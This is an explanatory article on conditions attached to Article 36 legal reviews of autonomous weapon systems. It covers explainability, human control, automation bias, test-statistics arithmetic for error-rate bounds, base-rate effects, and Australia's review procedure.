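# Conditions attached to legal reviews of autonomous weapons: explainability and human control

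## Legal reviews of weapons and approval with conditions

A legal review of a weapon is a state's assessment of whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Military or government lawyers usually carry it out, with help from engineers and doctors, before the armed forces field the weapon. The reviewers assess the weapon under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, and any other international law that binds their state. A review can end in approval, rejection, or approval with conditions. A condition is a restriction or requirement on the weapon's later use, design, training or monitoring, and the approval depends on it.

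Conditions matter especially for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. For these weapons, lawyers and diplomats most often discuss requiring explainability, strict human control and protection against automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily). All three conditions are hard to turn into orders that a soldier can follow and someone else can later check.

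### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state.

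Article 36 requires a reviewer to determine whether a weapon would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, set out the usual reading of these words in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006). On that reading, Article 36 aims to keep out weapons that would violate the law in every circumstance and to restrict weapons that would violate it only in some. Poison is forbidden however an army uses it, whereas an accurate missile is unlawful only in some uses, such as when a commander fires it at a crowd of civilians. If the drafters had written only "all circumstances", a reviewer could answer yes or no. Because they also included "some", the reviewer often has to answer with a list of circumstances, which is close to being a condition. The ICRC accordingly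 accepts that a reviewing authority may approve a weapon with restrictions on its operational use, or may demand changes before approving it.

Dutch practice suggests that conditional approval can be routine. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states, based on their answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Dutch commission can recommend approval, conditional approval or rejection, and it reported that only very few weapons or ammunition types had ever passed without conditions or restrictions. This is one country's account and gives no figures, but it shows that conditional approval was not devised specially for autonomous weapons.

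### The reviewer's steps

Article 36 prescribes no method. The ICRC guide and Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, nevertheless describe much the same sequence:

1. **Does the duty apply?** The reviewer asks whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare, and whether it is new. A "means" can be equipment that injures nobody by itself but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, gives the example of a surveillance system that processes information for targeting. An old weapon becomes reviewable again if a modification alters its function.
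2. **Does a specific rule prohibit or restrict it?** Treaties and customary law (the binding rules that grow out of consistent state practice) ban some weapons outright, such as biological weapons and lasers designed to blind permanently. They restrict the use of others, such as landmines.
3. **Does a general rule prohibit or restrict it?** IHL forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. It forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. It also forbids widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

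At each step, the reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use. Almost any weapon can be used unlawfully, and Article 36 does not require a state to foresee every possible misuse.

If no existing rule covers a weapon, the ICRC adds a further test based on the Martens Clause, a treaty provision under which reviewers ask whether the weapon is compatible with humanity and the public conscience. Buchan thinks state practice does not support using the clause as a free-standing test and treats it as an aid to interpreting other rules. The disagreement matters more for autonomous weapons than for most because, as Buchan acknowledges, a free-standing test would powerfully constrain machines that target people with little human control over the use of lethal force.

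Buchan also applies the steps to an autonomous incendiary weapon, where they produce a condition. The duty to review plainly applies. No treaty or customary rule bans incendiary weapons altogether, though a 1980 protocol prohibits certain uses. But the general rule against unnecessary suffering protects people, so on Buchan's account it rules out burning enemy soldiers but not objects. The reviewer should therefore approve the weapon for use against structures or unoccupied vehicles and forbid its use against personnel.

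The customary rule, as the ICRC guide lists it, is slightly looser than Buchan's condition because it allows anti-personnel use when no less harmful weapon is feasible. Two competent reviewers could therefore write different conditions for the same weapon. A reviewer can limit the weapon to "vehicles with nobody in them", but a person or sensor must still establish at the moment of attack that a particular vehicle is empty.

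### What the reviewer cannot see

Much of IHL is like this. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan, decide on and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to minimise civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the likely harm disproportionate.

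A reviewer cannot settle any of these questions in advance. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who hears rustling and fires blindly into dense woodland. She probably commits an indiscriminate attack. If she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an attack from that wood, she probably does not, even though she fires the same rifle. Proportionality is even harder to assess in advance because it requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Both are hard to quantify, and the reviewer does not know how much military value the target will have on the day or who will be next to it.

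States and scholars disagree about how far a weapon's legal review should consider targeting. The United States Department of Defense told Boulanin and Verbruggen that targeting issues generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful, because resolving them may require the facts of a particular operation. Boulanin holds that reviewers should assess whether an autonomous weapon can comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

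The second position is more persuasive for autonomous weapons, because the first relies on a user who sees the circumstances and applies the law to them, as a person firing a rifle does. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, points out that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know, when activating it, exactly which target it will strike, or when or where. Programmers have decided beforehand which sensor readings will count as a target. Suppose enemy troops occupy a house when the commander activates the weapon but leave before it strikes. The house may no longer be a military objective, and the weapon may be unable to detect the change. The commander's assumptions have to hold for as long as the weapon runs, and the people who tested and reviewed the weapon are often best placed to know what could make those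 assumptions false.

The reviewer therefore assesses the weapon without knowing the circumstances of a particular attack, and the commander who knows those circumstances may not know much about the weapon. Conditions pass the reviewer's findings on to the commander. When a review shows that a weapon makes it harder to comply with these rules, Buchan wants the reviewer to tell commanders so in the approval and to set out what they must consider before using it.

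### How a condition takes effect

A condition has no effect if it is recorded only in the lawyers' file. The ICRC guide gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which a commander might find difficult to use lawfully against targets among civilians. The reviewing authority should attach conditions to its approval, and the armed forces should write them into the weapon's operating procedures or the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when and how they may use force. The ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a 2021 factsheet, likewise says that the reviewer's determination must take effect in development or procurement, whether it approves the weapon, halts it, changes it or restricts its use. When Australia restricts a weapon's use, its standard wording is that the weapon is generally lawful, subject to "employment considerations".

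Belgium relies on doctrine and training to implement legal restrictions on weapons. When its review commission finds that a particular use would be unlawful, it says so in its legal advice and recommends that the forces publish doctrine on the weapon and train people accordingly. The defence ministry's legal department generally has to approve new doctrine, so lawyers can check how the restriction has been written into it. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Belgian ballistics specialists tested non-lethal projectiles by firing them at surrogates for the human body and running numerical models of the impact. The commission used these studies to identify lawful ways to use the weapons and recommended guidelines for users, notably on safety distances. A safety distance is an unusually good condition because it can be based on tests, soldiers can remember it, and investigators can measure it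 afterwards.

How binding a condition is depends on the country. In the Netherlands, the defence minister's decision binds the armed forces, and conditions go into operating instructions or directives from the Chief of Defence. They can include a requirement to review the weapon again after a certain period. The Belgian commission's findings are advisory, though the forces usually follow them. In the United States, a reviewing attorney acting alone generally could not attach conditions. The attorney can advise that a weapon needs a training programme or particular rules of engagement, but the department develops and issues those rules through separate procedures, sometimes with different lawyers, so a sound restriction can be left out.

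### Three kinds of condition

Boulanin and colleagues sort the ways of controlling an autonomous weapon into three groups. They were writing about human control in general, not review conditions, but they expect legal reviews to reflect these measures. The grouping is also useful for sorting what a reviewer might require.

**Limits on the weapon** restrict the types of target it may engage, the area it covers, the time it runs and the effects it produces. They can also require a fail-safe and a way to switch the weapon off. Engineers can build in some of these limits, and users set others before or during a mission. An advantage of built-in limits is that the machine can enforce them itself. The weakness is the target profile, the set of technical features by which the weapon recognises a target. A profile describes features such as heat, weight, speed or shape, but legal protection depends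 on what a person is doing or how an object is being used, which can change within minutes. A profile that fits a tank carries much less risk than one that fits a type of truck civilians also drive.

**Limits on the environment** confine the weapon to places without civilians, or require the forces to keep civilians out while it operates. They can make up for a crude target profile. A profile for trucks, for example, is less dangerous in an area from which the forces have reliably excluded all civilian trucks. But these limits depend on conditions outside the weapon, which someone has to keep checking.

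**Requirements on people and interfaces** concern who supervises the weapon, what training they have, what their screens show them and whether they can intervene in time. Some of these requirements take a numerical form. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run a group of unmanned vehicles safely:

$$N_h = N_v + N_p + 1$$

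The number of humans needed, $N_h$, is the number of vehicles, $N_v$, plus the number of payloads they carry, $N_p$, plus one safety officer. Two vehicles with one payload each would need five people. Errors may go unnoticed if there are too few people, and coordination suffers if there are too many. A reviewer could write this number into an approval and an inspector could check it by counting the people present, although the count would not show whether anyone was paying attention.

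At the 2019 workshop behind the study, some participants thought that better technology might one day overcome the difficulties autonomous weapons pose for IHL, so that users would need less and less control. Others thought that IHL requires human judgement about each attack, however capable the machine. In practice, both groups accepted that users should at least exercise control over the weapon's parameters, over its environment and through human–machine interaction. Boulanin and colleagues warn that human involvement at earlier stages, such as design, cannot substitute for control at the point of use. Meeting every design condition therefore does not satisfy the conditions that apply to the commander.

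### Human control, automation bias and explainability

Human control is the ability of people to decide on, limit, supervise and stop a weapon's use of force. Boulanin and colleagues argue that the user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the specific environment of use, and must exercise judgement and intent in specific attacks. An operator who has a working stop button but no idea what the weapon will do next meets only a small part of this standard.

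Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. It threatens any condition that only requires a person in the loop, because a person who approves everything the machine proposes would meet the condition as worded without serving its purpose. Boulanin and colleagues say that human supervision in general is no panacea. The supports they describe include training that teaches operators when to trust the machine, displays that show how accurate its information is likely to be, and procedures that divide a decision among several people.

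Explainability is the degree to which a person can be given a true and usable account of why a system produced an output. Reviewers need such an account for their own work, but developers cannot always say why a modern AI system, especially one built on neural networks, behaves as it does. Such a system may have an excellent test record in telling combatants from civilians, yet Buchan warns that without a sound technical explanation its success may be "more luck than judgement". If the technical experts cannot satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan expects strict conditions: defensive use only, stable and predictable environments only, or direct human control at all times. A reviewer who imposes the last condition has in effect approved a different weapon, because an autonomous weapon no longer selects and engages targets by itself if a human directly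 controls every engagement.

Operators also need explanations, but of a different kind. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a user needs to know enough to predict what a system will do in the circumstances and what may follow, but does not need deep knowledge of its inner workings. When the system fails, however, users without deeper understanding can suffer what engineers call "automation surprise", which has been a factor in numerous plane crashes. A condition that a system "must be explainable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who needs the explanation and what that person should be able to do with it.

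### Who reviews, and who checks the reviewers

All this applies only if a state conducts reviews, and few are known to. In *International Law and Weapons Review* (2021), Jevglevskaja found at least twenty states that have review processes or have officially confirmed having them. The ICRC had counted nine in 2006. The Protocol had 174 parties when Jevglevskaja wrote. No newer original count has replaced this one; Buchan's figure of fewer than twenty was published in 2026 but comes from a 2019 article. Twenty may be too high, since some states, including Russia, Italy and Finland, are on the list because they told diplomatic meetings that they comply. It could also be too low, since a state may review its weapons without telling anyone.

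States mostly keep the results of their reviews secret. According to the ICRC guide, they have no obligation to publish their findings or share them with other states, although parties to the Protocol must share their procedures. Belgium does not classify its reviews but restricts access to those who need to know. Sweden lets the public request unclassified documents. In the United States, the 2006 guide reported that most reviews were unclassified and open to freedom-of-information requests, while the 2017 compendium describes the records as classified, so access appears to have narrowed, or at least the official description of it has changed.

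The campaign group Article 36 (2016) noted that no mechanism exists for international oversight of legal reviews and that states have agreed no international standards for conducting them. Outsiders usually cannot find out which conditions a review imposed, let alone verify that anyone met them.

The United States and Israel conduct reviews without being parties to the Protocol. American policy has required them since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. The United States says it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind it even as a non-party. Israel calls legal reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but it has not called Article 36 a customary duty either. Buchan argues that both states must still review weapons before fielding them, because every state has to respect and ensure respect for IHL. That duty would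 be narrower than Article 36, because it would not require a review during study or development and would assess the weapon only against IHL.

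## An armed robotic vehicle: turning test results into conditions

Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects and engages targets by criteria its programmers set in advance. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when it travels slowly over stable terrain in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed over unstable terrain in bad weather. Buchan suggests that the reviewer can give commanders a checklist of considerations, so that they deploy the vehicle only where its use would comply with the rule of distinction.

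Buchan does not write out the checklist, and writing it is most of the work. A lieutenant who reads "low speed" and "good weather" still does not know whether to switch the gun on at 20 kilometres an hour in drizzle. Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson argue in *New capabilities in warfare* (2013) that lawyers need to know how forces will use a weapon so they can help write meaningful operational guidelines that account for its technical problems. For this vehicle, the lawyers and engineers would have to agree on numerical limits for speed and weather.

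### What the tests covered

The results in Buchan's example cover two combinations of speed, terrain and weather: low speed on stable terrain in fair weather, and high speed on unstable terrain in foul weather. With two settings for each factor, there are eight possible combinations, so six are missing. Nobody knows yet how the vehicle performs at low speed in rain, or which factor causes most of the errors. If water on the camera lens causes the errors, a speed limit will not prevent them.

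The engineers can test the missing combinations, or the reviewer can exclude them from the operating envelope, the range of circumstances in which engineers have tested the system and the reviewer has approved it. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe legal reviews as a way to restrict such weapons wherever they cannot "predictably and reliably" comply with IHL. On that view, an untested combination belongs outside the envelope even if no test has shown the vehicle failing there.

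The engineers then have to find where performance starts to fall. Suppose they test the vehicle at 5, 10, 15 and 20 kilometres an hour, and errors start to increase somewhere between 10 and 15. The reviewer would probably set the limit at 10, the highest speed at which the vehicle performed well. A limit of 12 might be just as safe, but the engineers didn't test that speed.

### The parts of a checkable condition

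Nobody can be shown to have broken the condition "Use with appropriate care", because a commander could claim to have met it with or without studying the weather, the route and the people nearby. But an investigator can check a condition such as "The gun does not fire autonomously above 10 kilometres an hour" by comparing the vehicle's speed record with the time of each shot.

A checkable condition has a measurable limit, evidence for that limit, a named person or device that checks it, and a consequence for crossing it. The table lists five conditions for Buchan's vehicle in this form. All the numbers are illustrative.

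| Limit | Evidence | Who or what checks | If the limit is breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed:** autonomous fire only at 10 km/h or below | Trials at four speeds, with errors climbing above 10 km/h | The vehicle's speed sensor, which a technician calibrates before each mission | The software locks the gun until the operator re-arms it |
| **Terrain:** paved or packed-earth routes with slopes under 5 degrees | Trials on these surfaces and slopes | A route planner beforehand, then tilt and vibration sensors | The gun locks, and the operator steers the vehicle back to the route |
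| **Weather:** daylight, no rain, snow or dust, and at least 1,000 metres of visibility | Daylight trials in clear air | The operator, with a visibility meter, before activation and every 15 minutes | The operator turns autonomous fire off and tells the commander |
| **Surroundings:** at most 20 civilians in a marked area of one square kilometre | The rate of false alarms in trials, multiplied by the number of civilians | A drone crew, who count people just before activation and keep watching | The commander suspends the mission |
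| **Time:** one hour per activation | Exercises that measure how quickly the count of civilians goes out of date | A timer in the vehicle | The gun locks until the commander authorises a new activation |

Several of these rows match limits that the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) recommends for a new treaty. The treaty would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of an operation, and the situations of use. The ICRC thinks a rigorous legal review should already impose many of these limits.

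The conditions in the table differ in strength. The vehicle can enforce the speed limit itself and record that it did so. The weather limit depends on an operator who may be tired, under fire, or standing in clear air while the vehicle drives into a dust cloud half a kilometre away. The limit on civilians is weaker still, since a drone crew cannot count people who are indoors. A reviewer who knows this can compensate by drawing the area away from houses.

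The reviewer should also think through the consequences in the last column. If the vehicle accelerates to escape an ambush and its gun locks, the soldiers beside it lose covering fire when they most need it. Their commander will want an override. The reviewer should settle in advance whether one exists, who holds it and whether the operator must then aim and fire the gun by hand. Otherwise the soldiers will improvise, and may breach the condition the first time it puts them in danger.

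All the evidence in the table also comes from one version of the vehicle and its software, so changes after approval can make it out of date. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* observes that the pace of front-line innovation in Ukraine already strains American policy on weapons reviews.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the engineers run a series of trials in which volunteers playing civilians cross the vehicle's path, and the vehicle never targets one. Its true error rate could still be above zero, since a vehicle that wrongly targets a civilian once in a thousand encounters would usually get through a hundred trials without doing so.

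The size of error rate that a clean record can rule out follows from simple arithmetic. If the true error rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

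The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, 300 clean trials support a claim that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, 300 clean trials in a row would happen at most about one time in twenty. To support a rate of 0.1%, the engineers need about 3,000 clean trials. If the series includes one error, they need about 475 trials instead of 300 to support 1%.

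The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred video frames of one volunteer crossing a road are much closer to one trial than to 300. The same problem arises, less obviously, if ten volunteers in similar clothes make thirty crossings each, because the vehicle might handle all ten well and still fail on a man in a long coat carrying a spade.

The bound applies only to the circumstances of the trials. Suppose the engineers run 270 trials in fair weather and 30 in rain, all without an error. The pooled total of 300 seems to support a bound of 1%, but the 30 trials in rain support only about 10%, and a commander operating in rain needs the 10% figure. To support 1% separately in all eight combinations of speed, terrain and weather, the engineers need 2,400 error-free trials, and testing every combination by night as well as by day would take 4,800. A narrow operating envelope therefore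 takes far fewer trials to justify than a wide one, which gives the armed forces a practical reason to accept restrictions.

Buchan's example also overlooks combatants who are wounded or surrendering, whom the law protects. The vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians, but a soldier with raised hands is still a combatant, so classifying him correctly does not establish that attacking him would be lawful. The engineers would have to run separate trials with people who are surrendering, lying wounded, or trying to surrender while still holding a weapon.

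The ICRC doubts that any test programme could be enough. It argues that using autonomous weapons against people is "difficult if not impossible" to reconcile with the rule of distinction, because human movement and behaviour in war vary without limit while the weapon relies on a generalised target profile. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, which would rule out Buchan's vehicle regardless of the weather. Buchan treats the vehicle as something a reviewer can approve with restrictions. The ICRC's objection is strong here because the conditions in the table restrict where the vehicle goes but do not help it recognise a surrender.

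### Enemies, surprises and stricter conditions

The arithmetic also holds only if encounters in battle resemble those in the trials, and an enemy has good reason to make them differ. If its soldiers discover that the vehicle ignores people who carry a rifle under a blanket, they will all do the same, and an error that was rare in trials will become the normal case. They could also try to make the vehicle shoot civilians, perhaps to discredit the army that uses it. More trials of the same kind would not help against either tactic. The engineers would need a separate team to play the enemy and search for failures, and even then the most they could report is that the team had found none.

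The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, because of hacking, deception and other countermeasures. It compares them with precision-guided bombs, whose users need to know whether they steer by satellite signal or by laser, since an enemy can fake a satellite signal or block a laser with smoke. A commander who uses Buchan's vehicle likewise needs to know what its sensors measure and what might make them give false readings.

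McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, describes two other risks. Automated systems tend to fail when they face challenges that developers did not build their control systems to handle. They are also prone to "runaway failure" if no person can intervene. A frightened soldier may shoot one civilian by mistake and then stop, whereas a faulty program may repeat the mistake until the ammunition runs out. A cap on the number of engagements per activation, which the software could enforce with a simple counter, would limit the damage but would not make the first mistake less likely.

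The opacity of neural networks is only one of Buchan's reasons for doubting good test records. Developers may have trained a system on incomplete, synthetic or biased data, and it may then behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. A system that keeps learning may develop new behaviour after the tests. Enemies may also reprogram a system or disguise what it sees, for instance by altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. An explanation of the vehicle's behaviour could at least show the reviewer which features the vehicle relies on, though how much the explanation adds to a good test record is partly an experimental question.

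If the technical experts cannot resolve these doubts, Buchan's strict conditions apply: defensive use, stable and predictable environments, or direct human control. If those measures are technically impossible or still inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that the armed forces cannot lawfully deploy the weapon. Buchan's restrictions are sensible, but their wording is closer to a general standard such as "appropriate care" than to a specific rule such as a speed limit.

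**Defensive use** is an unclear condition because it doesn't limit whom the vehicle can shoot. A vehicle guarding a gate, for example, may encounter delivery drivers, refugees and lost children. IHL defines an attack as an act of violence "whether in offence or in defence", so the rule of distinction is no looser for a weapon on guard. A checkable version of the condition might allow the vehicle to fire only from a fixed, surveyed position and only at people who have crossed a marked inner fence.

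**A stable and predictable environment** needs limits like those in the table. The reviewer also has to decide how long the environment must stay stable. A quiet road can fill with people within minutes if shelling starts in the next village, and the reviewer can't foresee that from the vehicle's test record.

**Direct human control** depends on a working radio link. Jamming can break the link, and with a delay of a second or two, the operator may approve a shot at someone who has already dropped their weapon. The condition should therefore set a maximum delay and require the gun to lock if the delay exceeds it or the link fails. A technician can test that the gun locks in both cases before every mission.

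A simpler condition is that learning be switched off during use. Lundgren and Wood (2026) think in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that systems able to learn in real time and alter their own program almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that permissible fielding requires. The test record describes the program as it was during the trials, and a learning system may be running a different one within hours. If learning is off, a technician can check within seconds whether the evidence still applies by comparing the software's digital fingerprint with that of the tested version.

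### Why the environment belongs in the condition

An error rate does not by itself reveal how many mistakes a weapon will make, because that also depends on what is around it. Consider a different weapon, one that searches for military vehicles. Suppose, for illustration, that it detects 95% of them and wrongly selects 1% of the civilian objects it meets. If $M$ is the number of military vehicles in the area and $C$ the number of civilian objects, then on average:

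$$\text{true selections} = 0.95 \times M \qquad \text{false selections} = 0.01 \times C$$

The same weapon gives very different results in two areas that each contain 20 military vehicles.

| | Busy area | Cleared area |
|---|---|---|
| All objects | 1,000 | 40 |
| Military vehicles | 20 | 20 |
| Civilian objects | 980 | 20 |
| Expected true selections | 19 | 19 |
| Expected false selections | 9.8 | 0.2 |
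| Share of selections that are correct | 66% | 99% |
| Chance of at least one false selection | Over 99.9% | 18% |

The calculations for the last row assume that errors are independent. In the busy area, about one selection in three is wrong, although the weapon is working as it did in the trials. A reviewer who approved it because of its 1% false-alarm rate, and set no limit on the surroundings, would have approved both uses. The table of conditions for Buchan's vehicle therefore limits the number of civilians. With 300 clean trials supporting a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, a limit of 20 civilians keeps the expected number of false selections at or below 0.2, provided that the vehicle encounters each person once. If it patrols past the same 20 people five times, that number could rise towards 1, so the limit on civilians has to be combined with the time limit.

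Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, works through a similar problem in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). His hypothetical drone loiters over an area and dives into armoured vehicles. In testing, it identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If an area held 10 armoured vehicles and 100 school buses, the drone would on average select about 10 of each.

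Trumbull does not conclude that the drone is unlawful. The commander could restrict its use to nighttime, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and program it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where buses generally park overnight. In a city, the operator could also choose a smaller munition to protect people near a correctly identified target.

The exclusion distance is a good condition because the drone can enforce it and investigators can check the flight record against a map. But it depends on an accurate list of schools and on drivers parking their buses beside them, so it would protect very few buses in a town where drivers take them home. The night-only rule reduces the likely number of deaths more than the number of mistakes, since an empty school bus is still a civilian object. If the engineers measured the one-in-ten error rate by day, they need to measure it again in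 the dark before a reviewer can rely on it.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Even in the cleared area, the illustrative weapon has an 18% chance of selecting at least one civilian object while it finds 19 military vehicles. Reviewers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

One option is a **fixed threshold**. University of Queensland's *Holding autonomy to account* (2021) argues that developers must test each function that engages a legal duty against a standard set in advance. No internationally recognised standard exists, so each state has to derive its own from its legal obligations. According to the article, the standard for telling lawful from unlawful targets would be higher in a complex city than in a remote, uninhabited place. A fixed threshold is easy to check and hard to adjust afterwards to suit the test results. But two states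 could set different thresholds for the same weapon and both claim to have followed the law. The base-rate calculations also show that a threshold for the error rate alone can permit a use that goes wrong one time in three.

Others **compare the weapon with human soldiers**. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, reports proponents' argument that autonomous weapons could outperform human-operated ones and cause less harm to civilians. Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller's *Beyond the Ban* is about this comparison. It contrasts "techno-pessimists", who think autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with IHL, with "techno-optimists", who think they eventually will and could make armed conflict less violent. The comparison is attractive because soldiers also make terrible mistakes, and it would be odd to reject a weapon for errors that soldiers make more often.

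It is hard to carry out, though. According to the University of Queensland article, it is challenging, "if not impossible", to determine whether a machine meets the standard expected of a human in the same situation, because conflict is so varied and uncertain. Engineers could put soldiers through the same 300 trials as the vehicle, but volunteers on a test range would not frighten them as an ambush would. Somebody would also have to decide which soldier to compare the vehicle with. A tired conscript at a checkpoint sets a lower standard than the "reasonable military commander" whom the Yugoslavia tribunal used in the *Galić* case. Even if average error rates are equal, the risks can differ, because a hundred copies of one program might all make the same mistake at once, which a hundred soldiers rarely do.

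A third group **leaves the judgement to the commander**. Trumbull points out that the law requires reasonable, good-faith assessments, not certainty, based on the information that commanders have or reasonably should have at the time. Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues similarly say that users must be "reasonably confident" about how an autonomous weapon will operate before they deploy it. The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), argues that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction and hold these weapons to a standard that the law does not contain. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood also objects to treating reliability as a simple measure, because a weapon's reliability depends on the task and the user.

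McFarland's approach belongs broadly with this group. He treats the requirement for human intervention as risk management, in which the responsible person monitors the operation and responds to anything that unacceptably increases the risk of a violation. To do this, the person needs enough information about the attack and enough ability to change what the weapon does. McFarland does not say what level of risk is unacceptable, and he acknowledges that the law already permits some weapons that nobody can redirect after launch, including certain missiles.

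This third approach is closest to the existing law, but it works only if the commander receives the right figures. A figure such as "99% accurate" is nearly useless, since Trumbull's drone meets it and still attacks one school bus in ten. The commander needs a separate error rate for each kind of civilian object likely to be present, the circumstances in which the engineers measured each rate, and a recent estimate of how many such objects are in the area. Even these figures describe averages. Sari (2026) counts assessing reliability as part of verifying a target, but says the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object that the weapon engages.

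The ICRC gives the commander less discretion. In its view, users must ensure that every possible strike will comply with the law for as long as the weapon is active, and it would be indiscriminate to activate a weapon against military vehicles if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected" to trigger it. That test clearly rules out the attack in the busy area. The cleared area is a harder case, because a commander who expects 0.2 false selections per mission does not expect one on any particular mission, but an army that carries out ten such missions should expect about two.

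A reviewer can write a usable condition without settling the whole dispute. The approval can set a ceiling that no commander may exceed, such as 0.2 expected false selections per activation. Commanders would remain free to set a lower limit, and in a dangerous case would be obliged to. Investigators could check whether a commander had exceeded the ceiling. Commanders would still have to judge each attack, because an expected number below the ceiling does not show that the next person the vehicle selects is a lawful target.

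## Australia's review procedure: conditions across a weapon's service life

A limit on expected errors protects civilians only while the weapon, its software and its surroundings stay much as they were in testing. Australia has published an unusually detailed account of how it plans to keep its approvals up to date. Its revised guide to legal reviews, dated April 2024, has one part on definitions and responsibilities, one guiding legal officers through the traditional steps, and a new one on emerging technology, including autonomous weapons. Colonel Damian Copeland, then director of operations and international law in the Australian Defence Force, described the revision in the *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) on Articles of War, the Lieber Institute's blog. He wrote that until recently no state had publicly disclosed how it reviews autonomous weapons.

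### Who reviews, and when

As director, Copeland was responsible for conducting the force's Article 36 reviews. Lawyers can review only the projects they know about, so the Australian Department of Defence has made consultation compulsory. An internal instruction, released under freedom-of-information law, requires staff to involve the department's lawyers whenever they study, develop, adopt or acquire a new or "materially modified" weapon. They must do so at every formal decision gate, where officials decide whether a project goes ahead. Contractors have the same duty if their contracts include it. No such weapon may enter service without a legal review.

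For autonomous weapons, the guide extends reviews from the weapon's inception through acquisition and into service. Copeland describes three stages. In the informative stage, lawyers tell the designers which legal obligations the weapon must meet. In the determinative stage, they decide whether the weapon is lawful, before anyone uses it in armed conflict. In the governance stage, which lasts as long as the weapon is in service, they monitor whether it remains lawful.

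Early advice gives the reviewer more options. If a lawyer points out during design that operators must be able to call off an attack, the engineers can add a radio link. If the lawyer first raises this after the government has bought 500 drones without one, the remaining choices may be to severely restrict their use or to carry out an expensive refit. Australian Defence Magazine describes an initiative called Lawful by Design, which helps manufacturers treat legal requirements as design requirements and tries to persuade defence buyers to ask bidders for evidence of compliance with IHL.

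### Reviewing what the machine does

A traditional review focuses on a weapon's effects on people and objects, and normally leaves the targeting rules to the commander. Copeland proposes an extra "functional review step" for weapons whose software performs part of the targeting. The reviewer identifies each function that the targeting rules govern, the rules that apply to it, the standard it must meet and the circumstances in which the weapon will perform it. The reviewer then obtains technical and performance data, analyses the legal risk in each setting, and decides how much human control each function needs. The reviewer also confirms who is responsible and identifies any problems of reliability, predictability or explainability that create legal risk.

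This step can come before the traditional review, or after it when engineers add AI to an existing weapon. The table applies the step to an imaginary drone that searches for and attacks tanks.

| Function | Legal rule | What the engineers test | Possible restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to the search area | Usually no targeting rule | Whether the drone can stray outside the area | A fixed boundary in the software |
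| Recognising a tank | Distinction | Errors with tractors, lorries and diggers, in each terrain and season | Use only in the terrain and seasons of the trials |
| Noticing that a crew has surrendered | The ban on attacking people who surrender | Whether it recognises raised hands, white flags and abandoned tanks | A person checks the video before each attack |
| Estimating who is nearby | Proportionality | How many people it overlooks, including people under trees | The commander makes the proportionality judgement before activation |
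| Breaking off an attack | Precautions | How late it can still turn away | No use if the radio link is down |

The engineers test these functions in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. Copeland notes that they may find that the weapon can perform a function lawfully in one situation but not in another. The reviewer can then set a condition based on that result.

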